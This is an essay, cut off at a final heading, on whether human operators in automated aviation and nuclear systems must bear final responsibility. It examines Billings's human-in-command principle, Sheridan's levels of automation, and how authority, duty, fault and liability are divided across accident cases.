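# Must humans bear final responsibility at all times? Human control and blame in automated systems

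## The principle that the human operator must be in command

Human-centred automation is an approach to designing systems in which machines do part of the work that people once did by hand. Its central rule is that a human operator, such as a pilot, driver or control-room worker, stays in command of the automation. The approach took shape in American civil aviation around 1990, and researchers have since applied it to air traffic control and cars. Some of them call the rule a requirement for a "human locus of control", meaning that control must rest with a person. This is unrelated to the personality trait that psychologists call locus of control.

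People who hold this principle usually also claim that the person in command bears final responsibility, meaning that he or she must answer for the outcome and cannot hand that duty to anyone else or to the machine. Most of the dispute over the principle concerns operators who have a few seconds and a misleading display, for whom this claim is much less obvious than it is for a captain with a sound aircraft and hours to think.

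### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The idea goes back to 1960s research on remotely operated lunar vehicles.

Before an airliner departs, the pilots load a flight plan into the flight management system, the computer that handles most of the navigation. After takeoff they engage the autopilot, which receives its targets from that computer and can control the aircraft's attitude and thrust until the landing roll. The pilots still have to check that the aircraft is doing what they asked, change the plan when a controller or a thunderstorm requires it, and take the controls if the automation fails. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Charles Billings (1991) of NASA's Ames Research Center in California warned that the new equipment relieved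 pilots of routine chores but gave them programming to do, more modes to keep track of and far more information to absorb. His report is the main source for the principle in the form later writers use.

Automation is a matter of degree, usually measured on a ten-level scale associated with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The table condenses his 1992 list, as given in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005).

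| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion after approval | Approves or withholds approval |
| 6 | Acts on its suggestion after a limited delay | Can veto during the delay |
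| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, then reports only if its program so determines | May never learn of the action |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, fits level 4. It locates nearby aircraft, works out whether one of them is a threat and selects a climb or a descent, but the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre and is physically able to ignore the advice. The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for responsibility, because it changes what happens when the operator is slow or confused: at level 5 the machine does nothing, while at level 6 it acts without the operator's approval. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and two colleagues later added a level 6.5, intended for emergencies,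 at which the computer announces what it is about to do and does it, with no time for a veto.

The scale is useful as vocabulary but has been criticized as a guide to design. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, doubt that such frameworks predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. The scale also doesn't specify the level of automation at which the human is no longer in command. Billings excluded the top level by definition, since a fully autonomous system leaves the human no critical role once its designers have finished, but he didn't say which lower level should be the limit.

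### Why the idea arose around 1990

Billings asked why anyone was worried about automation in the cockpit. Highly automated airliners with two-pilot crews had been flying for about ten years, and in that time accident rates in United States air transport had stayed level or fallen. He cited a comparison by Lautmann and colleagues which suggested that the more automated aircraft had substantially fewer accidents than older types, and he thought this was probably correct. Ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew that the aircraft is approaching terrain, had sharply reduced one of the worst kinds of crash since airlines began fitting them in 1975.

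The Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US airlines, put automation first among the issues in its 1989 national plan for improving safety through human factors. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the airlines had assumed that they should automate as much as possible, expecting less work for pilots and safer flights. They got much of what they expected, but also incidents and accidents that made them doubt the assumption. The association complained that the industry lacked "a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding what to give the machine and what to give the pilot.

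The accidents Billings listed involved different failures. At Detroit and Dallas, the crews of a Northwest MD-82 and a Delta 727 apparently took off without checking that they had configured the aircraft correctly. The automatic warning meant to catch this omission failed in both cases. Designers had added such warnings as a backup to the crew's own checks, but after years of dependable service crews had come to treat them as the main safeguard. An Indian Airlines A320 hit the ground at Bangalore while its automation was operating as designed, but in a mode that did not suit the situation. The pilots failed to notice a serious loss of airspeed, among other things. Off San Francisco, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 was at the limit of its ability to control the aircraft after an engine failure, and the crew missed several clearly visible instruments that showed this.

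Billings argued that these cases formed a new class of preventable accident. They do not show that automation made flying more dangerous overall, and he did not claim that they did. Forecasters expected passenger numbers to grow by 75 per cent by the end of the century, so even a constant accident rate would have meant more crashes.

NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the industry met to discuss cockpit automation at Carmel Valley, California, in August 1988, and Norman and Orlady (1989) published the proceedings in *Flight deck automation*. NASA's *Report of the workshop on Aviation Safety/Automation Program* records a smaller meeting of about 30 people in October 1989, which covered air traffic controllers' workstations as well as cockpits. *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (Orlady, 1991) describes how NASA staff also telephoned pilots of the newer aircraft types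 who had filed confidential incident reports and asked them a prepared set of questions. Billings wrote his philosophy of automation in 1991 in response to an explicit request from the airlines.

### From responsibility to command

Billings defined human-centred automation as "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". The definition caught on, and the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, adopted it. On its own it is rather weak, since plenty of automation works cooperatively with people without being under their command. The principles Billings attached to it are stronger.

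They form a chain. The premise is that the human operator bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Billings assumed this and did not argue for it: US regulations already placed the responsibility on the pilot in command, and gave that pilot "essentially unlimited authority" with which to fulfil it. From the premise he drew the axiom that the human operator must be in command. If pilots are to keep the responsibility, they must keep the authority that goes with it. He applied the same reasoning to air traffic controllers, who answer for keeping aircraft apart, and noted that even the plans for a heavily automated control system left that duty with them. (The 1991 report is a little loose with its labels and calls the responsibility itself axiomatic; Billings later separated premise from axiom, and extended both to any system of people and machines.)

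Apart from regulations, the axiom rests on the fact that machines fail, and digital ones fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Somebody must be there to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep the aircraft flying until the automation recovers. Aircraft also fail in ways their designers did not expect. Billings cited the catastrophic engine failure of a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989 as an example. He argued that people are good at picking out a signal in noise, reasoning under uncertainty and coping with problems nobody has met before, whereas computers could do these things only in narrow, well-understood domains.

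That last claim was a judgement about the computers of 1991, and it is the part of the argument that technical progress could weaken. Billings seems to have seen this, since he allowed that the aviation community might one day consider a different view, but only after designers had proved conclusively that their automation would not have the failures and inadequacies that made a human necessary. The axiom can therefore be read partly as putting the burden of proof on designers.

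Under this principle, designers should not use automation to load an aircraft, or the airspace, beyond what people could manage if the automation failed. Automation should assume command only in situations defined in advance, and even then a human must be able to overrule it easily. Billings also wanted automation to be "accountable", but only in the sense that it should be able to explain its actions when the pilot asks, while people remained answerable for the consequences.

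Some aircraft already in service fitted the axiom poorly. The A320's control system prevented pilots from flying outside preset limits. The MD-11 automatically reconfigured its hydraulic, electrical and other systems after certain failures. Pilots could reverse these changes, but their procedures did not encourage them to. Billings described these aircraft with some admiration, but he expected the independence of automation to become "a major battle ground" in the coming decade.

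### What the corollaries demand of a cockpit

Requiring the pilot to be in command achieves nothing if the pilot does not know what the aircraft is doing. In his corollaries, Billings sets out what else must be true for the pilot to be in command, and each one places a demand on cockpit designers.

To command effectively, the operator must be involved. The pilot needs an active role throughout the flight, whether handling the controls or managing the machines that do. Billings thought that some accidents, including the China Airlines one, happened at least partly because crews had become too detached from the details of the operation. He therefore asked designers to leave pilots with real tasks, not invented ones. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, whose 1980 guidelines he built on, had already warned against "make-work". One option he raised was for the automation to seek the pilot's consent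 before acting, instead of the common arrangement where it proceeds until the pilot objects. This roughly amounts to preferring level 5 on Sheridan's scale to the levels above it.

To be involved, pilots need information, so the cockpit must continuously show the flight's state and progress and what the automation is doing. Pilots ask for all the data they can get, but they cannot take it all in, and nobody can predict what they will miss. The Bangalore crew, for example, had an airspeed display in front of them but did not take in what it showed. The form of the information therefore matters as much as the amount. Displays should remove clutter at critical moments and make the most urgent item prominent.

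The operator must also be able to monitor the automation itself. Critical flight computers usually run in duplicate or triplicate, comparing results and excluding a unit that disagrees. In most aircraft of the time, pilots learned of a discrepancy or failure only when it was serious enough to disrupt the function, and the usual instruction was then to take over. Billings objected that nobody can take over without delay if they don't know what the system has recently been doing. To satisfy this corollary, a cockpit must keep the pilot informed about the automation while it is still working.

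People can monitor automated systems only if those systems are predictable. A pilot recognises a fault by comparing what the aircraft does with a mental model of what it normally does, and this comparison fails if normal behaviour is baffling. Billings gave the example of a function that levels an aircraft off at a chosen altitude. Some high-performance types approached that altitude so fast that pilots doubted the aircraft would level off. They intervened to slow the climb, which switched the function off even though it had been working properly. According to Wiener, pilots of highly automated aircraft often asked what the machine was doing and why, and Billings regarded such questions as a sign of bad design. He recommended automation that flies roughly as pilots do, so that departures from the familiar pattern stand out.

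Two further corollaries make monitoring mutual. The first is that automated systems must be able to monitor the human, because people make mistakes. A computer could flag a waypoint in the western hemisphere that sits between two in the eastern, or a command to shut the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engined aircraft in flight, which crews had done at least twice. The second is that each part of the system, human or automated, must have information about what the others intend to do, because errors in a plan can't be detected without knowing the plan.

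Command is therefore a matter of degree. A captain who is well informed but has had nothing to do for six hours meets part of the standard, as does one who is busy with a system that nobody can predict. Billings admitted that the requirements can conflict, since more information can make a system harder to understand and more flexibility can make it harder to predict. He held that where designers had to compromise, they should err towards keeping the human involved. He presented the principles as open to argument and based them on accidents, incident reports and long experience of working with pilots, not on an experiment comparing cockpits built this way with others.

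### The phrase "human locus of control"

Billings extended the argument in two later works. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996) covered the aviation system as a whole, and *Aviation Automation* (1997) expanded and revised his technical papers. The phrase "locus of control" became shorthand for the principle, but Billings used it only in passing in the 1991 report, where he remarked that an aircraft needs a pilot to control or manage it wherever the locus of control may be, even if the pilot is on the ground.

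Later writers trace the principle to Billings and David Woods, a human-factors researcher at Ohio State University. Woods's paper for the Carmel Valley workshop, published in the 1989 proceedings, discussed how automation had affected people's roles in industries other than aviation. Inagaki credits both men with the claim that "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". Because he cites two separate works for this one sentence, it is safer to read it as his summary of their shared position than as either man's exact words.

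In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) acknowledged that the field regarded the principle that "a human locus of control is required" as essential, but he argued from a probabilistic model that it is unwise to follow it in every situation. His title refers to allocating *responsibility* between human and computer, where Billings would more likely have written of functions or authority. Responsibility is different from both, and much of the later argument depends on that difference.

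Billings starts from the responsibility that regulators place on pilots and concludes that pilots must have command. He does not show the reverse, that whoever has command must answer for everything that follows, including a fault that a manufacturer built in or a warning that never sounded. The crews at Detroit and Dallas were in command by any formal test, and they had apparently skipped a check. But the device meant to catch the omission had also failed, and Billings's argument gives no way to divide responsibility between the crews and whoever was responsible for the device. The argument can even be used against its own premise. If a pilot must be involved and informed in order to command, then a pilot whose cockpit prevents both is not effectively in command, and the case for holding that pilot responsible is much weaker.

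## Effective authority and final responsibility are different things

The crews at Detroit and Dallas were in command when they apparently skipped a check. Whether that makes them responsible for the crashes depends on what "responsible" means, because the word has several senses and a crew can be responsible for an accident in one sense but not the others.

### Causing an accident, having to prevent it, being at fault and having to pay

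In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. As captain, he had a duty to keep his passengers safe. His drinking caused the wreck, though he said winter storms were responsible. The courts held him liable, and he was morally to blame for the deaths. Because all of this falls on one man, the single word "responsibility" seems to cover it. In accidents involving automation, the duty, causation, liability and blame are often spread across several people and machines.

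Causing an outcome is the least demanding relation to it, since a storm or a broken device can do it. At Detroit, the missed check and the failed warning both contributed to the crash. A duty to prevent harm comes with a job and exists whether or not anything goes wrong. Moral fault is a judgement of how somebody behaved. Liability is a legal burden that a court can place on a party that did nothing wrong, such as an employer who must pay for an employee's mistake.

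As human-factors writers use the phrase, final responsibility is closest to a duty. A captain has this duty before the aircraft's doors close, and must also account for what happens afterward. A captain who did everything anyone could have done and still lost the aircraft has to answer for the outcome but does not deserve blame for it.

Philosophers usually hold that someone is morally at fault only if they had both control and knowledge. The two conditions go back to the third book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where an act is involuntary if it comes about through force or ignorance. A man carried off by the wind is not to blame for where he ends up. Someone who gives a friend medicine without knowing it will kill him is usually not to blame for the death.

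Aristotle recognized that compulsion and ignorance don't always fully excuse people. Nobody would throw cargo overboard for its own sake, but people on a ship in a storm choose to do it, and he judged such acts mixed but closer to voluntary ones. He also refused to excuse people who caused their own ignorance, for example by getting drunk. By the same reasoning, a pilot who never opened the manual isn't excused by failing to understand the automation.

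### What an operator needs in order to command

An operator has effective authority over a system when they can actually direct or stop it. This requires information, an understanding of that information, skill, enough time and working controls. An operator who lacks any of these has only nominal authority, meaning that the rules put them in charge of the system but they may be unable to control it.

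The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in 2013, had full formal authority over the aircraft. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, described what happened, drawing on the accident report. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster but chose an autopilot mode that made the aircraft climb towards the higher altitude set in the system. The pilot then switched the autopilot off and pulled the thrust back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed, and neither the two pilots nor an observer noticed the change. The crew tried to abandon the landing at 100 feet, but it was too late. Sheridan thought more training was one answer, but he also asked whether such systems had become too complex for busy people to understand when they need to.

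Even an operator who would eventually understand the situation may not do so in time. Sheridan described pressure to give air traffic controllers a more supervisory role, in which automation spots a possible collision and calls them to the screen. He doubted that a controller would always have time to drop another task, take in the situation, decide and reach the aircraft by radio. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, pilots whose engine fails on the takeoff roll have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin stopping.

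Skills fade when people do not use them. *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), from the Volpe Center, a US government research centre, summarises a talk given there by Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University. She said pilots fly manually for two to seven minutes of an average flight. They spend the rest managing systems and talking to people on the ground, so they get less and less practice at manual flying, which they may suddenly have to do.

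Operators sometimes cannot take over from an automated system. On modern jets, a digital computer runs each engine. The crew can move the thrust levers or shut an engine down, but they cannot perform the computer's functions themselves in flight. If they distrust the computer, their real chance to act is before takeoff.

The phrase "human in the loop" obscures these differences. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an information loop from a control loop. People in an information loop are kept informed, which is the everyday meaning of keeping a colleague "in the loop". A control loop, in engineering, is a path from sensor to controller to actuator and back. A person can be fully informed and still have no means of acting on the information, as at level 7 of Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts and then always reports to the human.

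On the same scale, Inagaki treats the operator as the final authority up to level 5 (approval) but not from level 6 (veto). This supplies the boundary of human command that Billings left open, but only for formal authority. An engineer who has an hour to veto a proposal (level 6) may have far more effective authority than one who must approve, within seconds, a proposal that nobody could check in that time (level 5). Even with TCAS, at level 4, pilots have only five seconds to begin the recommended manoeuvre or be sure that the advice is wrong.

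### What "human-centred" leaves open

Some of the confusion comes from the term "human centered automation". In *Human centered automation: oxymoron or common sense?*, Sheridan (1995) complained that the idea was fashionable but its precise meaning was "not well or commonly understood". He wrote that its advocates gave the human three jobs: monitoring the automation, supervising subordinate and presumably less intelligent subsystems, and stepping in when the automation fails. He added that people may not do these jobs well.

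The jobs also have different requirements. Someone who monitors the system needs good displays, but is only in the information loop if they have no means of intervening. A supervisor needs working controls and time to plan. Someone who steps in after a failure needs practised skill at short notice, which long hours of successful supervision do not maintain. A designer can therefore equip an operator for one job, leave them unable to do another, and still call the whole system human-centred.

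Other definitions of human-centred automation set different standards. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US regulator's human-factors design standard, contrasts automation that supports its users with automation installed simply because the technology is available. By that definition, an aircraft whose computers block commands that would exceed a safe limit might well count as human-centred, since the limit helps the pilot. It would not count under the definition in Inagaki's *人間中心の自動化* ("human-centred automation", 2018), whose core requirement is that a person makes the final decision. Neither definition determines who is to blame when something goes wrong.

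### From responsibility to authority, and back

Inagaki wrote that authority and responsibility go together, so those who can exercise authority have to answer for the result. He warned his Japanese readers against taking the principle as flattery that only ranks people above machines. Aviation gives pilots so much authority, he explained, because they are the first to be held to account after an accident and cannot stop to ask for permission while trying to prevent one.

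*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 work by Woods and colleagues, quotes Billings as holding that people who are to remain responsible for safe operation "must retain effective authority", which is a demand on designers and regulators. Billings did not argue the reverse, that a pilot who was in command is therefore at fault. That conclusion doesn't follow from his claim, just as requiring every surgeon to have a licence doesn't imply that every licence holder is a surgeon.

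Billings's conditional does imply its contrapositive, that people without effective authority should not carry the responsibility. Someone who does not share his premise can therefore use the conditional to argue for giving people less responsibility rather than more authority.

Being in command doesn't make an operator blameworthy unless their authority was effective at the moment that mattered and they used it worse than a competent person would have. Inagaki suggests something like the first condition when he ties responsibility to people who *can exercise* authority, but he doubts that all drivers meet it. Pilots have to keep proving their knowledge and skill through regular training, while licensed drivers can choose whether to maintain their skill and don't need special training when they buy a car with advanced assistance. Some older people would rather not drive but have no other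 way to manage daily life. Inagaki concludes that there is a fundamental problem with making all drivers equally responsible.

Drivers choose to drive and could study the systems they buy, so a driver who ignores the manual is partly to blame for not knowing what is in it. But study can fix only part of the problem, because it can't give a driver another two seconds to react.

### Four combinations of authority and responsibility

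A person can have both authority and responsibility, only one of them, or neither. In the table, "responsibility" means having to answer for the outcome.

| | Has to answer for the outcome | Does not have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Has effective authority | A captain dealing with a minor fault in a sound aircraft, with time to think | Managers who impose a procedure while their technicians face the fines |
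| Lacks effective authority | Technicians who must follow that procedure to the letter | A driver with an automatic gearbox, as far as the choice of gear is concerned |

The captain's case is typical in aviation. According to Aerospace America (2026), Pritchett told an American aerospace conference that year that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically handle them quietly as part of the job. The gearbox case is also ordinary, and it shows that the classification applies to particular functions, since the same driver has authority over the steering and answers for it.

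*Behind Human Error* summarises a study of a nuclear power plant by Hirschhorn (1993). After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed and comprehensive work procedures, and the plant's management required staff to follow them word for word. The procedures were inevitably incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, and situations arose that none of them covered. Technicians were in the wrong if they broke a bad procedure, and also if they followed it and got a bad result. Waiting for formal permission to deviate would have greatly slowed the work.

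Woods and colleagues call this a responsibility-authority double bind, in which people answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think necessary. The plant's licensed staff could be fined personally for errors but were unsure how much freedom they had to act. They coped by running a covert system of work, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Official channels for correcting a procedure were slow. *Behind Human Error* suggests this was because easy corrections might have seemed to undermine the policy of strict compliance.

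A computer can create the same bind without any manager issuing an order, even if its output is called "advice". The book's other example is an expert system, a program that encodes specialist knowledge. It asks the user for data about a fault and works out the diagnosis. Users who want to reason about the problem themselves have to do so separately. They still answer for the diagnosis, and they can be wrong in three ways: by rejecting a correct solution, by accepting a mistaken one, or by rightly suspecting a mistaken one but failing to find a better one.

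*Behind Human Error* reports that the limited research on splitting authority from responsibility consistently finds that organisations that do so cope poorly with surprises outside their planned routines. The double bind is therefore unsafe as well as unfair to the person caught in it. A technician who will be in the wrong either way has good reason to choose the action that is easiest to defend afterwards, which may not be the best one for the plant.

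### Can a pilot delegate authority but not responsibility?

In her 2026 talk, Pritchett said that a person can delegate authority to the automation and revoke it, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". She was describing US flight rules, which hold the pilot in command responsible regardless of how much automation is in use, and criticising the result. According to Aerospace America, she argued that supervisors have to detect subtle problems in increasingly complex systems and then take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. Most automation cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the supervisor, who therefore has to wait for something to happen.

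The formula holds for the duty to oversee the flight. A captain who hands the controls to the first officer still has to see that the flight goes safely, and has at least as much duty to do so after handing them to an autopilot. Fault can't be transferred to someone else either, but it may never arise. If a pilot engages an approved system in the conditions it was built for, monitors it as trained and has no way to catch a failure in time, the pilot has done nothing wrong. Liability is different because people can and do transfer it through legislation, contracts and insurance.

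The formula also assumes that the pilot delegated the authority. That fits an autopilot, which pilots switch on and off themselves, much better than it fits an engine computer. The manufacturer gave that computer control of the engine long before this crew arrived, and the crew cannot take it back in flight. If anyone delegated authority to the computer, it was the manufacturer, with the regulator's approval.

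Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to a colleague. A first officer who takes the controls takes on a share of the duty and can explain afterwards what he or she was trying to do, whereas an autopilot takes on no share. Pritchett would rather ask more of the automation than hand the whole duty back to the captain because the captain is present and identifiable. She wants the automation to announce what it is doing and why, to ask explicitly for help as it nears its limits, and to explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can quickly grasp. These changes would not make the machine answerable, but they would restore some of the information and time that effective authority depends on, and a pilot who has those can more fairly be expected to answer for the flight.

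### A human must answer, but not necessarily the operator

Even if machines cannot bear responsibility and a human must, that human need not be the operator. Other people designed, bought, maintained and approved the system, and wrote its procedures. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, distinguish the sharp end of an organisation, where pilots, nurses and technicians deal directly with the process, from the blunt end, where regulators, administrators and suppliers control the sharp end's resources and constraints.

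They illustrate the distinction with an airliner that crashed at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989. The aircraft could carry all the waiting passengers or enough fuel to reach its destination, but not both. The captain decided to leave some passengers behind and fly direct. The company overruled him, removed fuel and added a refuelling stop at Dryden. Freezing rain began after he landed there. He had to keep the engines running because the auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment to restart them. Safety rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. After several delays, he tried to take off with ice on the wings.

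People first blamed the accident on pilot error, a judgement that hindsight made easy. The official inquiry went further and set out the organisational causes in four volumes. The airline was new to jets and gave its crews little support, its parent company had little involvement in safety, and the regulator had lost staff and money while its workload grew.

The captain at Dryden could have refused to take off, so the case is not purely one of responsibility without authority. Refusing would have stranded a full aircraft, cost the airline money and exposed him to possible sanctions. Like Aristotle's sailors with their cargo, he made a choice, but other people had already removed the better options. He is probably still partly to blame for that choice. The company's blame does not reduce his, because blame, unlike compensation, is not a fixed sum for the parties to divide.

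Many cases are less clear than this one. Sheridan wrote in 2014 that hardware failures are usually detectable and can be blamed on whoever designed, installed or maintained the equipment. More often the cause is unusual weather, software that may not have been designed for exactly what occurred, or a slight misunderstanding about what information the automation had or what it was doing. Sheridan wanted system developers to have a policy with clear guidelines on who has which authority and responsibility. Developers could write such a policy for duties, and lawyers could write one for liability, but fault is hard to assign in advance because it depends on what each person knew and could still do at the time.

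## The case for holding a human finally responsible at all times

Billings based the pilot's responsibility on the regulations and didn't ask whether the regulations were right. Defending that responsibility therefore requires other arguments. Five are worth considering, though some are stronger than others.

### Designers cannot foresee every situation

The basic argument, stated in the National Academies' 1997 study of air traffic control, is that neither automation nor its designers can account for every possibility in a complex environment, so the operator's experience and judgement have to cover what the designers missed. This is a reason to keep a person present. To justify permanent responsibility, its defenders must also show that the person should be free to override the automation, since otherwise their judgement is useless, and should have a duty to do so when safety requires.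 Someone who merely has permission to step in can always wait and say afterwards that the machine was working as approved.

Aircraft do fail in unforeseen ways. In August 2005, a software anomaly on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth let the flight computers use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The crew's documents gave no specific guidance for the upset that followed. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost thrust at low height on the approach to Heathrow. Investigators called the situation unprecedented and credited the crew with keeping the aircraft under control until it hit the ground with its wings level. The FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, the 2013 findings of a joint working group of the US regulator and the industry on how pilots use automated flight decks, includes both cases. Some interviewees feared that failures with no checklist were becoming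 more common. Modern avionics are so interconnected that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of faults.

Operators can't foresee everything either, and the skills they need to handle a surprise fade when they rarely use them on the job. At an industry meeting covered by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that airlines expect crews to fly manually when anything malfunctions, yet normally require them to use the automation from takeoff onwards. Investigators had identified a manual handling error as a factor in over 60 per cent of the accidents that the FAA working group reviewed.

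Pilots can forget what to do even in failures that designers foresaw. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a test that Au ran in 2005 with 16 Boeing 737 pilots. He told them he was studying new alerting systems, so that they would not revise beforehand, and sat them in front of a poster of the flight deck. Even without the stress of a real emergency, they had trouble identifying failures and choosing the right procedure, and they made mistakes in steps they were supposed to know by heart.

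The argument can still hold, because operators don't have to imagine a failure years in advance, as designers do. They only have to recognise that something has gone wrong and keep the system safe. The Heathrow crew could tell that they had to keep the aircraft from stalling without knowing why the engines had failed. For the same reason, the FAA group favoured teaching pilots which attitude and power settings will keep an aircraft flying when its sensors are unreliable, since pilots can use those settings without diagnosing the fault.

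Much of the objection is therefore about training. It still holds where the failure misleads the crew and leaves them little time, because a responsible human may then be unable to prevent a crash. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a false reading of the angle between wing and airflow led the automation to push the nose down repeatedly, and neither crew saved the aircraft.

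### How often operators rescue a system

Human rescues are harder to document than human mistakes because a prevented accident seldom leads to an investigation. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned a survey of events in which people saved a situation after automation failed. Lackman and Söderlund (2013) describe two of these events, both at nuclear power stations, in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*.

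In October 1989, vibrations in a turbine at the Vandellós nuclear power station in Spain sheared the pipes carrying its lubricating oil, which caught fire. Hydrogen leaked from the damaged generator and exploded. The fire destroyed electrical cables and melted the compressed-air pipes that drove most of the station's valves, and sea water flooded the reactor building because somebody had left a door open. The reactor shut itself down, but it still needed cooling. Pressure in the primary system came within 0.4 bar of the point at which a large loss of coolant could have occurred, and the temperature came within 5 °C of the point at which cooling could have failed completely. The operators concentrated on keeping the two remaining circulation fans running, and staff worked the valves by hand. By the next day they had restored heat removal.

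In July 2006, a short circuit in a switch outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden caused a surge that knocked out several of the units meant to guarantee an uninterrupted power supply. The reactor started to shut down automatically, but two of the four backup diesel generators did not come on line by themselves. Signals from some sensors also stopped reaching the control room, so the operators could not see the position of the control rods. After 22 minutes they connected the two diesels by hand, recovered their instruments and confirmed that the rods were where they should be. The investigation concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power subsystems had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours, but two of the four were still working.

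Lackman and Söderlund chose these events because the operators had helped, so the events don't show how often operators help. The operators in both events also depended on equipment. If the designers at Vandellós had left the wheels off the valves, the operators there could have done much less, however brave they were.

Aviation has better numbers. Pritchett's 20 per cent figure for malfunctions very probably comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights and record the threats they face and the errors they make. The FAA working group used aggregate results from 9,155 such flights around the world and reported malfunctions as a threat on 20 per cent of them. Chandra and colleagues trace the figure to that report and a 2017 update. The observers also recorded adverse weather on almost 60 per cent of flights, and found that only one flight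 in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight management system.

The working group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". That seems right, but it is weaker than the claim that pilots save one flight in five. A malfunction that a crew handles with a checklist may be minor, and another system might have contained it anyway.

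ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from the American pilots' union, ignores this difference. Between 2007 and 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. Using the 20 per cent figure, the article concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. (Twenty per cent of 629,000 is about 126,000, and dividing that by 0.8, on the assumption that human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, gives the published number.) ALPA calls this a thought exercise, and it does show how much routine work accident files leave out. But it greatly overstates how many accidents pilots prevented, because it assumes that every malfunction would otherwise have led to one.

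Pritchett also said, according to Aerospace America, that in just over half of accidents something technical fails and the pilots cannot resolve it. The FAA group's figures differ, though she may have been using other data. Malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of the 26 accidents the group reviewed and a threat in over half of its 20 major incidents, which crews had brought under control. In the group's data, malfunctions are therefore more typical of the events that crews survive than of those they don't, which would support her case. However, the samples are small, and the group selected them for their relevance to controlling the flight path.

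*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) explains why the record of human performance consists mostly of failures. Analysts implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents, and planners have used that figure to justify reducing the human role. But hardly anyone collects data on what people do right. Pilots and controllers don't report it, because they regard adapting to small disturbances as part of the job. When the NASA team looked for such adaptations in recorded flight data, they found crews resetting the target speed or slowing the descent early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. Analysts using the usual methods would not have studied these flights, because nothing went wrong on them.

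We still don't know how many accidents crews prevent. NASA and the FAA set up a joint project, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, to measure the pilot's contribution in a Boeing 737 simulator because little or no quantitative data existed. Case studies suggest when crews do well. Chandra and colleagues examined five accidents selected by the FAA and found that experienced crews made timely, effective decisions, while time pressure and a high workload seemed to make a good response harder.

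All of this supports keeping skilled people in place with working controls, but it doesn't yet show that they must bear final responsibility. The people who turned the valves at Vandellós might have done so just as willingly if the law had held only the company responsible.

### A machine cannot answer for what it did

Another argument is that someone must answer for harm after it happens. People who have lost relatives in a crash want someone to explain what happened, accept a penalty if one is due and make amends. A computer can keep a log, and a well-designed one can explain its actions, but it has nothing to lose through a penalty or to offer as amends. Switching off a faulty computer protects future passengers but doesn't punish anyone. If the automation held final responsibility, no one would be there to accept a penalty or make amends, so a human has to hold it.

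Human factors researchers have long connected responsibility with the division of labour between people and machines. In *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995) asked airline pilots whether they would still be responsible for flying the aircraft in future, and credited the idea for the question to Billings and to a 1963 paper by Jordan. Jordan was an early critic of dividing work by listing what people and machines each do better. He thought such lists missed the way the two complement each other.

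As it stands, the argument does not show that the human who answers for a failure must be the operator. A company can pay far more compensation than a captain can. It may also be the only party able to explain what happened. After the upset near Perth, the people who wrote the software were much better placed to explain the anomaly than the crew, whose manuals did not cover it.

But the people who wrote the software could not say what the pilots saw, which indications they believed or why they chose to turn back or carry on. Only the pilots can explain that. A plant operator who made no choices at all would have nothing of this kind to explain. So the argument does put operators among those who must answer, as long as they have decisions to make, but it can't support holding them responsible for everything, including faults they could not have known about.

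### One named person prevents responsibility from vanishing

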